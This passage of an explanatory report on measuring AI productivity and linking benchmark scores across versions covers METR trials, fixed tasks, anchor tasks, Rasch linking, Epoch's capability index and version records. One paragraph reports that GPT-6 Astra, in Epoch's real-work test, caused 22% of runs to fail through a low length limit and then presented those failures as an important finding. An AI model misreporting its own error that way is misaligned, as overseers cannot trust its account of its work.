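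METR (2026) considers the new data unreliable, mainly because more developers were refusing to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. One developer compared working the old way to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

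Holding back a few tasks from a trial can hide most of AI's benefit. Suppose a developer has ten jobs that each take an hour by hand. AI saves 6 minutes on eight of them and 50 minutes on the other two, so it saves about 25% of the total time. If the developer holds back the two jobs where AI helps most, the trial will measure a saving of 10%.

METR describes several other problems, and most of them would also make the saving look too small:

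| Problem | Likely effect on the measured saving |
|---|---|
| Keen AI users refused to take part | Too small |
| Developers held back tasks that AI would speed up | Too small |
| Pay fell from $150 to $50 an hour | Probably too small, because people had less reason to put up with working without AI |
| Some developers didn't finish tasks they had to do without AI | Too small if these would have been the slowest |
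| Developers ran several agents at once | Too small if they counted time spent on other work |
| The quality of the work differed with and without AI | Could go either way |
| Developers took on different work because AI is good at it | Too large as a measure of AI's value, if that work matters less |

METR reasonably concludes that the true saving was probably larger than its estimates, but nobody knows by how much. METR cut pay while the tools were changing, which makes it harder to tell. A team that plans to repeat a trial should keep pay the same.

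*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) looked for signs of the problem in METR's published data. AI saved 12% of the time on tasks where the developer had predicted a saving of at least an hour, 5% on the others, and 6% overall. This fits METR's explanation, since developers held back the tasks on which they expected large savings. The support is weak, though, because TFD chose the one-hour cutoff after seeing that it gave a larger difference, and doesn't report uncertainty intervals.

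TFD also raised the estimate to 20% with a rough correction, which assumed that half of the developers and tasks were missing and would have shown large savings. But the 30% to 50% that METR reported is the share of developers who held back *some* tasks, so the share of missing tasks may be much smaller. TFD deliberately chose values that favor a large saving and doesn't offer 20% as a best guess.

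METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that newer AI models do speed developers up, but calls the trial's method "now unreliable". The claim about speed depends at least as much on METR's conversations with developers as on the trial.

### Would a fixed task have helped?

When researchers choose a fixed task, participants can't hold back the work that AI would help with most. The researchers are responsible for a bad choice, and anyone can inspect it. They also score everyone's work by the same rule, which makes differences in quality easier to see.

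Even with a fixed task, a trial will miss the keenest AI users if they refuse to risk being put in the control group, which works without AI. Others may quit when they learn which group they are in. If the slowest people in the control group drop out, those who remain will look fast, and AI will seem to save less time than it does. Google's trial lost only 3 of its 96 engineers in 2024, but a team that repeated it now might lose more. That team should report how many people refused to join and how many dropped out of each group, and ask everyone how much they normally use AI.

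A short task should reduce refusals, because someone who won't give up AI for half of their work over several weeks may be willing to answer one email without it. METR has considered shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay for similar reasons. In February 2026 it also listed fixed-task experiments as an option, but it does not appear to have published one since. In December, METR's home page still featured the early-2025 trial and no newer trial of developers.

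Other researchers still use fixed tasks, but their control groups can be small. In *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026), participants had 25 minutes for a set of programming subtasks. All ten people who solved everything they were assigned had used AI, but 62 participants had AI and only 14 did not. Even if AI made no difference, all ten would come from the larger group about 11% of the time. The tasks were also very hard for the time allowed, so readers can learn little about the other 66 people from the number of perfect results.

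The control group may also become slower over the years. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand and 48 with AI, a saving of 20%. If people get out of practice and later need 75 minutes by hand but still 48 with AI, the saving rises to 36% even though the product is no better. A team can spot this by publishing the time for each group as well as the percentage.

A team avoids all these problems when it compares two AI products, because nobody has to give up AI. Once most customers use AI for email, they are also more likely to be choosing between two AI products than between AI and no AI. The email program's maker could then use the previous version as the baseline and keep a small control group without AI only if it still needs to know how much AI helps.

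### When a product outgrows its task

A task can also stop measuring what it was designed to measure. In Google's trial, time on task depended on how fast people could read, write and test code with the AI's help. If an agent wrote the whole logging service, people would spend most of their time reading the instructions, waiting and checking its work.

Google's scoring rule would then favor people who accepted the agent's code without reading it, because the task was complete when the tests passed and checking the code would take extra time. If two products always pass the tests, the trial may mainly compare how fast their models write code.

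Even the meaning of "time" becomes unclear. Suppose someone takes 5 minutes to tell an agent what to do, works on something else for 40 minutes and then spends 15 minutes checking the result. The task has taken an hour, but only 20 minutes of the person's attention. If the task also takes an hour by hand, AI has saved either nothing or two-thirds of the time. Both measures are useful, since a waiting customer cares about the hour and an employer paying for the person's work cares about the 20 minutes.

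METR (2026) tried to measure attention using 5,305 records of its own staff working with Claude Code. It counted the ten-minute periods in which a person typed at least one message, counting each period once even if several agents were running. An AI model then estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the same work by hand. By these estimates, the work of the seven people in the study would have taken from 1.5 to 13 times as long without AI. The person with the highest figure averaged at least 2.3 main agents running at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52.

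METR treats these figures as a loose upper limit on AI's benefit. The AI model's time estimates were usually longer than people's, and staff used Claude Code for some work they wouldn't otherwise have done. METR's measure of attention is also crude. It might record only ten minutes for a person who types one message and then reads code for half an hour, the same as for someone who types "yes" and leaves.

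With a fixed task, researchers wouldn't have to guess how long the work takes by hand, because they could time a control group doing it. If the benchmark is meant to capture the benefit of running several agents, its task would have to include several jobs that people can do in any order. An email benchmark could use an inbox of 20 messages instead of a single email about a late order, and measure the person's total time on the whole inbox.

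### Supervision, quality and accepted work

When the AI does most of the work, supervision time is the natural replacement for time on task. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows the same developers at one company for 28 months, from before most of them used AI until it wrote most of their code. As its title suggests, reviewing can become the slow part of the job, so a product that writes twice as fast saves little time if its work takes just as long to check.

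A comparison has to combine supervision time with a measure of mistakes. Suppose an AI drafts 20 replies, three of which promise the wrong refund. One person approves them all in 2 minutes, while another spends 15 minutes and corrects all three. The careless person still looks better on time per correct reply, at 7 seconds against 45. But if each wrong refund later takes 10 minutes to sort out, the careless person's total is 32 minutes and the careful person's is 15. The careful person's total is lower whenever a mistake takes more than about 4 minutes to sort out.

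A team can measure how well people check an AI's work by planting mistakes in it. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) describes a company trial with six timed tasks. In one, developers had to debug a program containing eight planted errors, and their team lead counted how many they fixed. An email team could similarly plant wrong dates or refunds in a few drafts to see whether a product's interface makes mistakes easy to notice. To measure how often the AI itself makes mistakes, the team would also have to check replies to the unaltered messages.

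For the tasks that involved writing new code, the team lead knew which solutions had used AI when judging their quality, which could have biased the ratings in either direction. A blind judge is better, but some problems appear only long after the judging is done. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) cites research in which projects that adopted coding agents later had about 18% more code warnings and 39% greater complexity. In the same research, speed increased substantially only in projects where agents were the first AI tool, and very little where people already had AI in their code editors. The measured value of an agent therefore depends on which tools its users had before.

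A simpler measure is whether anyone accepts the work. Programmers usually submit code as a *pull request*, a proposed change that somebody else reviews before adding it to the project. According to research cited by *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026), project maintainers accepted 83.8% of 567 pull requests made with Claude Code. Acceptance matters to users, but the rate is easy to misread because people are unlikely to submit work they expect a reviewer to reject, and reviewers may miss faults or become less strict when they have more to review.

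Acceptance is more informative when the task is fixed. The same reviewers can judge work from two products without knowing which product made it, and the team can include every attempt, including those a user would normally throw away. The team should still record why the reviewers rejected a piece of work, because a reply that needs one word changed is much more useful than one the user has to rewrite.

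### Counting real work

A company can test an AI product without setting a task, by giving the product to some employees and counting how much work they complete. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three such experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The companies gave a random selection of developers access to GitHub Copilot before the rest. Across 4,867 developers, those who used it completed 26% more pull requests per week. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 46%.

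Many developers ignored the offer. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those with access signed up in the first two weeks, and reminders months later raised this to 42.5%. The researchers therefore estimated the effect on people who used Copilot. In its simplest form, this method divides the difference in output between the groups by the difference in their use of the tool. If offering Copilot raised output by 10% and use by 40 percentage points, the estimated effect on users would be 25%. Dividing also magnifies the error, so the estimate is less precise when few people use the tool.

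Unlike a fixed task, this approach covers whatever the employees really do, over months instead of hours, so nobody has to design a task or worry about whether it is typical. Because the assignment is random, any difference between the groups should come from Copilot or from chance.

The field experiments produce very noisy data. Developers at Microsoft averaged fewer than one pull request a week, and in most weeks they had none. Converting the result of Google's trial from time saved to output gives an interval from −3% to 67%. That is less than twice as wide as the interval of Cui and colleagues, even though Google had only 96 engineers. By the usual arithmetic, a fixed-task trial would need about 270 engineers to be as precise as the three field experiments, though its estimate would apply to only one task.

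Counts of completed work are also hard to compare across years. Cui and colleagues argue that pull requests within an organization stay roughly the same size because people follow established habits. This was plausible for the 2022–2023 version of Copilot they studied, which only completed code. An agent that writes and submits its own changes may divide the work differently. If a job that used to be one pull request becomes three, the count triples while the amount of work stays the same. Similarly, an email program that answers every message with "Thanks, we'll look into it" would greatly increase the number of replies.

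Field experiments also have trouble keeping a control group. Microsoft ended its experiment early, in April 2023, because developers without Copilot had begun asking for it. This was more than two years before METR's second trial, and Copilot was far less capable than the tools used in that trial.

### Asking users

Surveys are the cheapest way to compare products, and people can answer them without giving up AI. *The User Experience of AI-Based Chat Software (2025)* (Lewis and Sauro, 2025) describes a survey in which the usability research company MeasuringU asked 153 Americans in early 2025 to rate their recent experience with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. According to Scott's *You Finally Have a Yardstick for AI Chat*, MeasuringU surveyed 420 users in May 2026, this time including Grok.

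The products' 2026 ratings differed little. On the System Usability Scale, a ten-question measure scored from 0 to 100, the best and worst products were only 3.1 points apart, and the difference was not statistically significant. In ACSI's *AI Platforms* (2026), a set of customer satisfaction scores from March, all six products were also close, scoring between 71 and 76 out of 100. Such close scores may mean that the products are equally good, or that people are easily satisfied when they choose their own product and tasks.

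The Net Promoter Score varied more. It is the percentage of users who give a 9 or 10 when asked how likely they are to recommend a product, minus the percentage who give 6 or less. In 2026, Claude scored 28% and ChatGPT 7%. Scott treats this 21-point gap as real, but with around 105 users per product, the margin of error on the gap is also about 21 points, so it is on the edge of what chance could produce.

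In 2025, Claude scored 43% and ChatGPT 39%, and Scott says the score fell for every product that appeared in both surveys. The earlier survey had only about 50 people per product, so Claude's fall could be due to chance, though ChatGPT's probably isn't. Yet both products became much more capable over that period. Users may have come to expect more, or the newer users may be less enthusiastic than the early ones. We can't tell from the ratings alone whether the scores fell for one of these reasons or because a product became worse.

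The team could have people do the same task with the product in both years and have a blind judge score the results. If the scores rose while users' ratings fell, that would point to rising expectations. The team would also have to check that the two groups of users were similar, because people with more technical experience may ask harder questions and judge the answers differently. In MeasuringU's 2025 survey, ChatGPT users did an average of 4.7 out of ten technical activities, while Claude users did 7.0.

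Users can also estimate how much AI helps them, but METR's first trial gives good reason to doubt their estimates. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who typically said that AI made them three times as fast but that they produced only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Speed and value can differ because someone may, for example, use AI to quickly build an attractive chart that nobody needed. METR's own staff, who know how wrong such estimates can be, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

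### Predicting satisfaction from conversations

*UXBench*, the set of 7,400 cases mentioned at the start, falls between a survey and a fixed task. Researchers from Hong Kong Polytechnic University and the technology company Tencent took real conversations with a Chinese AI assistant and had 26 models write new replies to the same messages. Because every model answers the same requests, the comparison is fairer in this respect than ordinary user ratings.

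Users never see the new replies, so they can't rate them. Even in real conversations, users rarely give explicit feedback, and a sample of 40,000 sessions contained only 65 "dislikes". *UXBench* therefore also looks for signs of dissatisfaction, such as repeating a question or replying too quickly to have read a long answer. It scores the new replies with an AI model trained on about 17,000 other examples with explicit feedback. This model correctly predicted whether users had liked a reply 77% of the time. The best general-purpose model, Claude Opus 4.7, was right 75% of the time but missed 38.5% of the bad replies.

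A model's score depends heavily on the judge. DeepSeek R1's replies passed 93.3% of the time when a Gemini model judged them and 39.5% of the time with the specially trained judge. The trained judge also makes mistakes, and in the accuracy test it passed 27.6% of the replies that users had disliked. If it made mistakes at the same rate on the new replies, a model that wrote only bad replies would still score about 28%. GPT-5 mini scored 24%, so the judge's error rates must be different for the new replies, and nobody has measured them with real users.

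Newer models did somewhat better on *UXBench*, but the relationship was loose. Among 16 models, the rank correlation between release date and score was 0.52 (interval 0.02 to 0.85). *UXBench* suggests that users' expectations may rise along with the models. Nielsen (2026), in *UX Roundup*, makes the same point and recommends tracking how the threshold for satisfaction changes over time.

*UXBench* can't by itself show whether users' expectations have changed, because its judge learned what users liked in May 2026. If the judge stays the same, later models' scores will be comparable with today's, but the standard will gradually stop matching what users want. Retraining the judge on new feedback would fix that, but new scores would no longer be comparable with earlier ones. A team could keep the old judge, train a new one, and have both score the same saved replies. If the new judge gives lower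 scores to replies that the old one rated highly, expectations have probably risen. *UXBench Pro* (2026) makes the score depend on who the user is, so a product's score could also change just because different people have started using it.

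## How can results from different dates and task versions be compared?

Suppose 60% of the replies from last year's draft button had all the facts right, and 72% do in this year's version. The product may have improved, but the emails may also have become easier or the judge may have become more lenient. Teams have four main ways to find out, listed from strongest to weakest.

| Method | What it needs | When it fails |
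|---|---|---|
| Run the old product again beside the new one | A working copy of the old product | The provider has withdrawn the old product |
| Keep a core of tasks unchanged and replace the others | Enough core tasks to give a precise result by themselves | Products reach the ceiling on the core, or its answers leak |
| Link two versions of a battery through anchor tasks | Shared tasks of stable difficulty, and results from several products on each version | The anchor tasks become easier or harder |
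| Fit one scale to many overlapping benchmarks | Many products with scores on several benchmarks each | Scores are close to 0% or 100%, or products have different strengths |

### Running the old product again

If the team runs last year's button again today and it gets 66%, only 6 points of the 12-point rise come from the product. The other 6 come from something else in the test, assuming there were enough runs to rule out luck. Rerunning the old version separates the product's effect from the test's because both versions get the same emails, judge and server on the same day.

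In a trial with people, the team must recruit new participants and assign them at random to the old or new version. The result shows how much better the new version is for today's users, but not how last year's users would have done with it.

If the old version is no longer available, the team can still have the current judge score its saved replies. This reveals a change in the judge but not in the harness or the computer. As a precaution, the team can also build a simple reference program on a model with downloadable weights and run it in every round. The program never changes, so if its score changes by more than chance would explain, the test has changed.

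### Keeping a frozen core

A team can keep 30 of its 50 emails unchanged and replace the other 20 each year. It should compare years on the 30 core emails alone, because the score on all 50 also depends on how hard the new emails are. The core therefore has to be large enough to detect a difference on its own. In the earlier example of two email programs 10 points apart, a test with 30 emails needed about 1,100 runs of each program, and with fewer than 20 emails, no number of runs would have been enough.

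If the latest version does much better on the core than on the new emails, while the reference program does equally well on both, the developers have probably tuned the product to the core, or the core's answers have leaked.

Even a core set of tasks that stays secret becomes less useful as products improve. Once products pass nearly all of these tasks, the team needs harder ones and a way to compare the new scores with the old ones.

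### Linking scores through anchor tasks

In the Rasch model, the pass rate depends only on the difference between a product's ability and a task's difficulty. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predicted pass rates unchanged, so whoever fits the model has to choose a zero point. A common choice is the average ability of the products in the test. If this year's products are stronger than last year's, zero represents a higher level of ability this year, and the same task gets a lower difficulty.

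Anchor tasks, which appear unchanged in both versions of the battery, show how far the zero has moved. Suppose there are five:

| Anchor email | Difficulty on the old scale | Difficulty on the new scale | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late order | −1.2 | −1.9 | 0.7 |
| Change of address | −0.9 | −1.5 | 0.6 |
| Meeting clash | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.8 |
| Faulty product | 0.1 | −0.6 | 0.7 |
| Angry complaint | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.7 |
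| Average | −0.4 | −1.1 | 0.7 |

To convert a new score to the old scale, the team adds the average shift:

$$\theta_{\text{old}} = \theta_{\text{new}} + (\bar{b}_{\text{old}} - \bar{b}_{\text{new}}) = 1.0 + (-0.4 + 1.1) = 1.7$$

A product with an ability of 1.0 on the new scale therefore has an ability of 1.7 on the old one. If last year's best product had 1.2, the new one is ahead by 0.5. It should pass about 62% of runs on a task that the old one passed half the time. (Under the two-parameter model, the units can differ as well as the zero, so the team also has to match the spread of the anchors' difficulties.)

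The calculation assumes that the anchors haven't become easier or harder. Suppose a good answer to the angry complaint ends up in the new products' training data, and that task's difficulty on the new scale falls to −2.4 instead of −0.4. The average shift rises to 1.1, and every new product appears 0.4 better than it is. For a task near a product's limit, this overstates the chance of success by about 10 percentage points. The median shift is still 0.7, and a plot of the shifts would show the faulty anchor as an outlier. With 20 anchors, the same leak would raise the average shift by only 0.1.

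Luck also affects the difficulty estimates, so even good anchors won't all shift equally. If the shifts have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average shift has a standard error of 0.22 with five anchors and 0.11 with 20. This error is the same for every product on the new version, so it doesn't affect a buyer's comparison of two current products, but it can hide a year's progress. It also accumulates, so five yearly links with an error of 0.11 each have a combined error of about 0.25.

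Anchors should cover the same kinds of email as the full battery, because products may have improved more on complaints than on late orders. They should also be hard enough that current products sometimes fail them, because you can't measure the difficulty of an email that every product passes.

### The 1986 reading anomaly

Changing the test around an anchor can make its results impossible to compare, even if the anchor's wording stays the same. The best-known example is from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a US government program that regularly tests samples of schoolchildren. Its 1986 results seemed to show that 9- and 17-year-olds had become much worse at reading in only two years, which was hard to believe.

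Many of the questions were the same as in 1984, but they were in different booklets, in a different order and next to questions on other subjects. Albert Beaton and Rebecca Zwick led the official analysis. In 1988, the testing organization gave the old and new forms of the test to randomly chosen groups of pupils, so any gap between the groups had to come from the forms or from chance. The experiment showed that the changes in the test caused a substantial part of the apparent decline.

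The same thing could easily happen to the email team. Suppose the late-order email was the first task last year and comes after an hour of other tasks this year. If tiredness adds 20 seconds and the new version of the button saves 15 seconds, the product will look 5 seconds slower even though it has improved. The team should keep the anchors in the same position, with the same instructions and time limit. If the format has to change, the team can copy the 1988 experiment by giving half the participants the old format for one round.

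### When an anchor changes for only some test-takers

An anchor can also become easier for one group but not another. Educational testers call this *differential item functioning* and check for it by looking for questions that one group gets wrong more often than another group of equal overall ability.

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) estimated the difficulty of each question separately in every language version of translated AI benchmarks. About 100 models answered 250 school math problems in 11 languages and 400 MMLU questions in seven. The comparison was therefore between language versions of a test rather than between groups of test-takers. The study used the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages as anchors, to correct for one language being harder overall.

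After this correction, 48.3% of the remaining math problems and 31.8% of the remaining MMLU questions were significantly easier or harder than in English. Among the affected questions, the chance of a correct answer changed by about 38 percentage points. Swahili had the highest share of affected MMLU questions, at 69%.

These percentages leave out the anchors, which Dhar and colleagues chose for their stability. If none of the anchors shifted, the shares for the full sets would be about 36% and 24%. The models also had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and translation may affect larger ones less. Still, a company that translates its email battery into French shouldn't assume that each email is as hard as the original. It should check every anchor before using it to compare the two versions.

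New features can cause the same problem within one language. Suppose some email programs gain access to the user's calendar. The email about the meeting clash becomes much easier for them but not for the others. The team should stop using that email as an anchor, because its difficulty now depends on the program. It should still count towards the programs' scores, since checking the calendar is a real improvement.

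### Linking without shared tasks

If no task can stay the same between two versions, researchers can test the same models on both. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test of AI models on the strategy game *Slay the Spire*. The game is nearly ten years old, so the models know a lot about it. To find out whether this knowledge explained their scores, Epoch AI's researchers also tested the models on the sequel, which came out in 2026. At the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of runs in the original and 35% in the sequel.

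The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the rise doesn't mean that Astra is better at the sequel. Top human players win an estimated 85% of runs in the original and about 95% in the sequel, a difference of 1.2 on the Rasch scale. Adding 1.2 to Astra's result in the original gives a predicted win rate of about 41% in the sequel. Its actual win rate was slightly lower, so knowledge of the old game may have helped it a little in the original.

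This estimate is fragile, however. If top players really win 94% of runs in the sequel instead of 95%, the prediction falls to 36%, which almost matches the actual result. When test-takers succeed nearly every time, a small error in their success rate causes a large error in the link. A reference program that wins about half the time would give a much more reliable link.

### Adding harder tasks to an existing scale

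Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, combine shared tasks and shared test-takers in a method called Dynamic Boundary Evaluation. It keeps old tasks as anchors and writes new ones when a model is too strong or too weak for them. The researchers tried it on refusing harmful requests, not refusing harmless ones, following instructions and resisting pressure to agree with a mistaken user. For following instructions, it works like this:

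1. Software combines simple writing requests with constraints, such as a limit on length. There are 823 requests and 83 constraints, so the supply of possible tasks is huge.
2. A fixed panel of nine AI models tries each candidate task 40 times. The method keeps a task if at least one model passes it in 20% to 80% of runs. This left 183 anchor tasks.
3. The researchers fit the Rasch model to the panel's results and freeze the anchors' difficulties.
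4. A new model does a selection of anchors. After each one, the software updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the anchor that will reveal most about it.
5. If the new model's ability lies outside the panel's range, a search program creates tasks that the model passes about half the time. It gives each attempt a reward of $1 - 2|p - 0.5|$, where $p$ is the pass rate, and uses the rewards to decide which requests and constraints to try next.
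6. The nine panel models also try the new tasks. Their abilities are already on the scale, so their pass rates show how difficult the new tasks are.

The anchors were fairly stable. When Wang and colleagues removed one panel model at a time and refitted the scale, no model's estimated ability changed by more than 0.082. The estimated difficulty of individual tasks changed more, typically by about 0.1, which was 2.5 to 3.6 times what chance alone would produce if the Rasch model were exactly right.

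Extending the scale was less precise. On instruction following, the panel's abilities ran from −1.25 to 0.96. Falcon-H1R-7B scored 1.38 on the full set of anchors, so the method generated new tasks for it and kept 49 of them. The model's estimated ability was 1.76 using the new tasks and all the anchors, but 1.99 using the new tasks and only the anchors it had been given in the shorter test. The stated standard errors, 0.028 and 0.037, assume that the tasks' difficulties are known exactly. The choice of anchors alone changed the result by 0.23, so the real uncertainty must be several times larger.

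The method also requires a panel that can pass some of the new tasks. Falcon's ability at refusing harmful requests was about 3.3, while the best panel model's was 1.05. Under the Rasch model, that panel model would pass a task that Falcon passes half the time in only about 10% of runs, and an average panel model would pass it in about 4%. The difficulty estimates for such tasks would then be based on a handful of successes. The panel consists of open-weight models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, so the problem would probably be worse for a leading product. A team that copies the method should periodically add a stronger model to the panel, after testing it on the existing anchors.

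The email maker may find it simpler to write harder emails by hand, but steps 3 and 6 are worth copying. If the team runs several frozen programs on every new email before adding it to the battery, they will know the email's difficulty on the old scale.

### One scale for many benchmarks

Benchmarks from different organizations rarely share any tasks, but many AI models have scores on more than one of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use these overlaps to put models and benchmarks on one scale. The method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI publishes with different units. It predicts the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

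$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ controls how steeply scores rise with capability. This is the two-parameter model again, with a whole benchmark in place of a single task and an average score in place of a pass or fail.

Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark and 12% on a medium one, while a new model scores 88% on the medium benchmark and 50% on a hard one. If all three slopes are 1, the old model's capability is 2 units below the medium benchmark's difficulty and the new model's is 2 units above it, so the new model is 4 units more capable. This comparison depends on the medium benchmark because it is the only one both models took.

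Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They excluded models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks to ensure enough overlap. They set the scale's zero and units by giving the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

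The method is weakest near 0% and 100%, where the curve is nearly flat. With a slope of 1, the difference between scores of 50% and 51% corresponds to 0.04 units of capability, but the difference between 98% and 99% corresponds to 0.70. A few wrong entries in the answer key could account for that one-point difference. Ho and colleagues think they have overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for a similar reason: few models do well on them yet. The formula also assumes that scores can run from 0% to 100%, but guessing gives about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options.

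A single number for capability works better than one might expect. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) explains that scores on different benchmarks are highly correlated, even across subjects, possibly because models have a general ability somewhat like IQ or because companies work on every subject before each release. If the second reason is right, a high index score is weaker evidence that a model will be good at work its developers didn't target.

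Models also have particular strengths. In the 2025 analysis, Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which includes images. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives overall scores of 166 to GPT-6 Astra and 164 to Claude Fable 5.1. On an index built only from software benchmarks, Fable led 167 to 164. A software company that went by the overall index would have picked Astra, the model with the lower software score.

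The choice of benchmarks affects the result too. If someone split one benchmark into two similar halves, the formula would give the same questions twice the weight.

### Epoch's test on its own work

Epoch AI has compared its index with a test based on its staff's real work. In October 2026, it gave six AI models 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, data center research and research planning. Each model had roughly the information a new employee would get, its own workspace and one attempt per task. Epoch scored the results against the standards it applies to its staff, so 100% would mean the AI could take over the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for the highest score, 65%.

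Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* a 99% probability that Astra is the more capable of the two, as measured by the index.

The tie on the work tasks is consistent with the index, because a test with 11 tasks can easily miss a real difference. If the gap between the two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the 95% interval would run from a 17-point lead for one model to a 17-point lead for the other.

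The tasks also come from Epoch, and tasks from another employer could favor either model. The result mainly gives someone choosing a product a reason to try the leading models on their own tasks, even when an index ranks one of them higher.

The real-work test also includes things most benchmarks leave out. In one research task, GPT-6 Astra set the length limit for other models' answers too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A model can't make this mistake on a benchmark that checks only the final answer to a well-defined question.

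*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six newer models on real Epoch tasks, including the two in its title, which lead the index. None of the six met Epoch's standard for employees either. Comparing scores between the two rounds would measure progress only if the tasks and the graders' standards had stayed the same.

### When to retire a task

Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt. This is a sensible reason to retire a task, but it lowers the average score. If a model scores 65% on 11 tasks and 100% on a twelfth, its average is 68%. Removing the twelfth task lowers the average by 3 points, although the model hasn't changed. If a test keeps dropping the tasks AI has mastered, its scores could stay flat for years while the products steadily improve.

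Teams retire tasks for several reasons, and each calls for different treatment of the old scores:

| Reason | What to do with the task | What to do with old scores |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly every product passes | Move it to the tests for faults in new versions | For one round, publish the total with and without it |
| The answer has leaked | Stop using it to compare products | Recalculate earlier totals without it |
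| The instructions are wrong | Correct them and treat the result as a new task | Leave the old task out of comparisons |
| The scoring rule is wrong | Correct the rule | Score the saved answers again |
| Users no longer do this work | Replace it | Keep them, but start a new series |

The team should set the rule for retiring emails before it sees the results. Otherwise, someone may be tempted to drop the emails that the company's own product handles badly. The rule might be to retire an email once every current product has passed at least 95% of runs in two rounds in a row.

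Before replacing tasks, the team should run the old and new sets together for at least one round. If it plans to replace ten emails in January, it can run both sets in December on the same products. It then knows how much of any change in the total comes from the swap.

### Recording versions

Scores from different versions of a benchmark are easy to mix up. The French website Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that comparisons published after the two models came out had Fable ahead by 66 to 61 on a well-known independent index. Those figures came from an outdated version, and both models scored 53 on the current one. Putting Fable's 66 and 53 on the same chart would wrongly suggest that the model had become much worse.

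An index's scores can change even when its name stays the same. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from the 166 that Lee reported to 169 in Mantell and Stewart's October newsletter, and Fable 5.1's rose from 164 to 166. Such changes can happen because the index estimates all models and benchmarks together, so new results for some can change the estimates for others. In November, Epoch also switched to a new statistical method, which changed the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about 1 point on average.

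Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174. Bogaart and colleagues compare this with 169 for GPT-6 Astra, a gain of 5 points. With Lee's figure for Astra, the gain would be 8. Readers tracking progress should download all the scores on the same day instead of collecting them from announcements.

Many benchmarks don't provide enough information for such checks. Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks for its October newsletter and rated one "Verified" and three "Flawed". It didn't have enough information to reach a verdict on the other four.

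A small team can avoid most of this trouble with a version number and a short record for every round. Any change that could affect a score, including a new judge or time limit, gets a new whole number, so battery 2 becomes battery 3. Correcting a spelling mistake in the documentation only changes battery 3 to 3.1. The record should list the tasks, instructions, scoring rule, judge, harness, product versions, settings and dates, and include the saved answers and any conversion used to link the scores.

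The published result can then be one line: "Draft button 5.2, battery 3, judge 2, November 2026: 61% of 2,000 runs, and 66% on the 30 emails shared with battery 2." Readers can see from this that only the 66% is comparable with a battery 2 result, and only with the earlier score on the same 30 emails.
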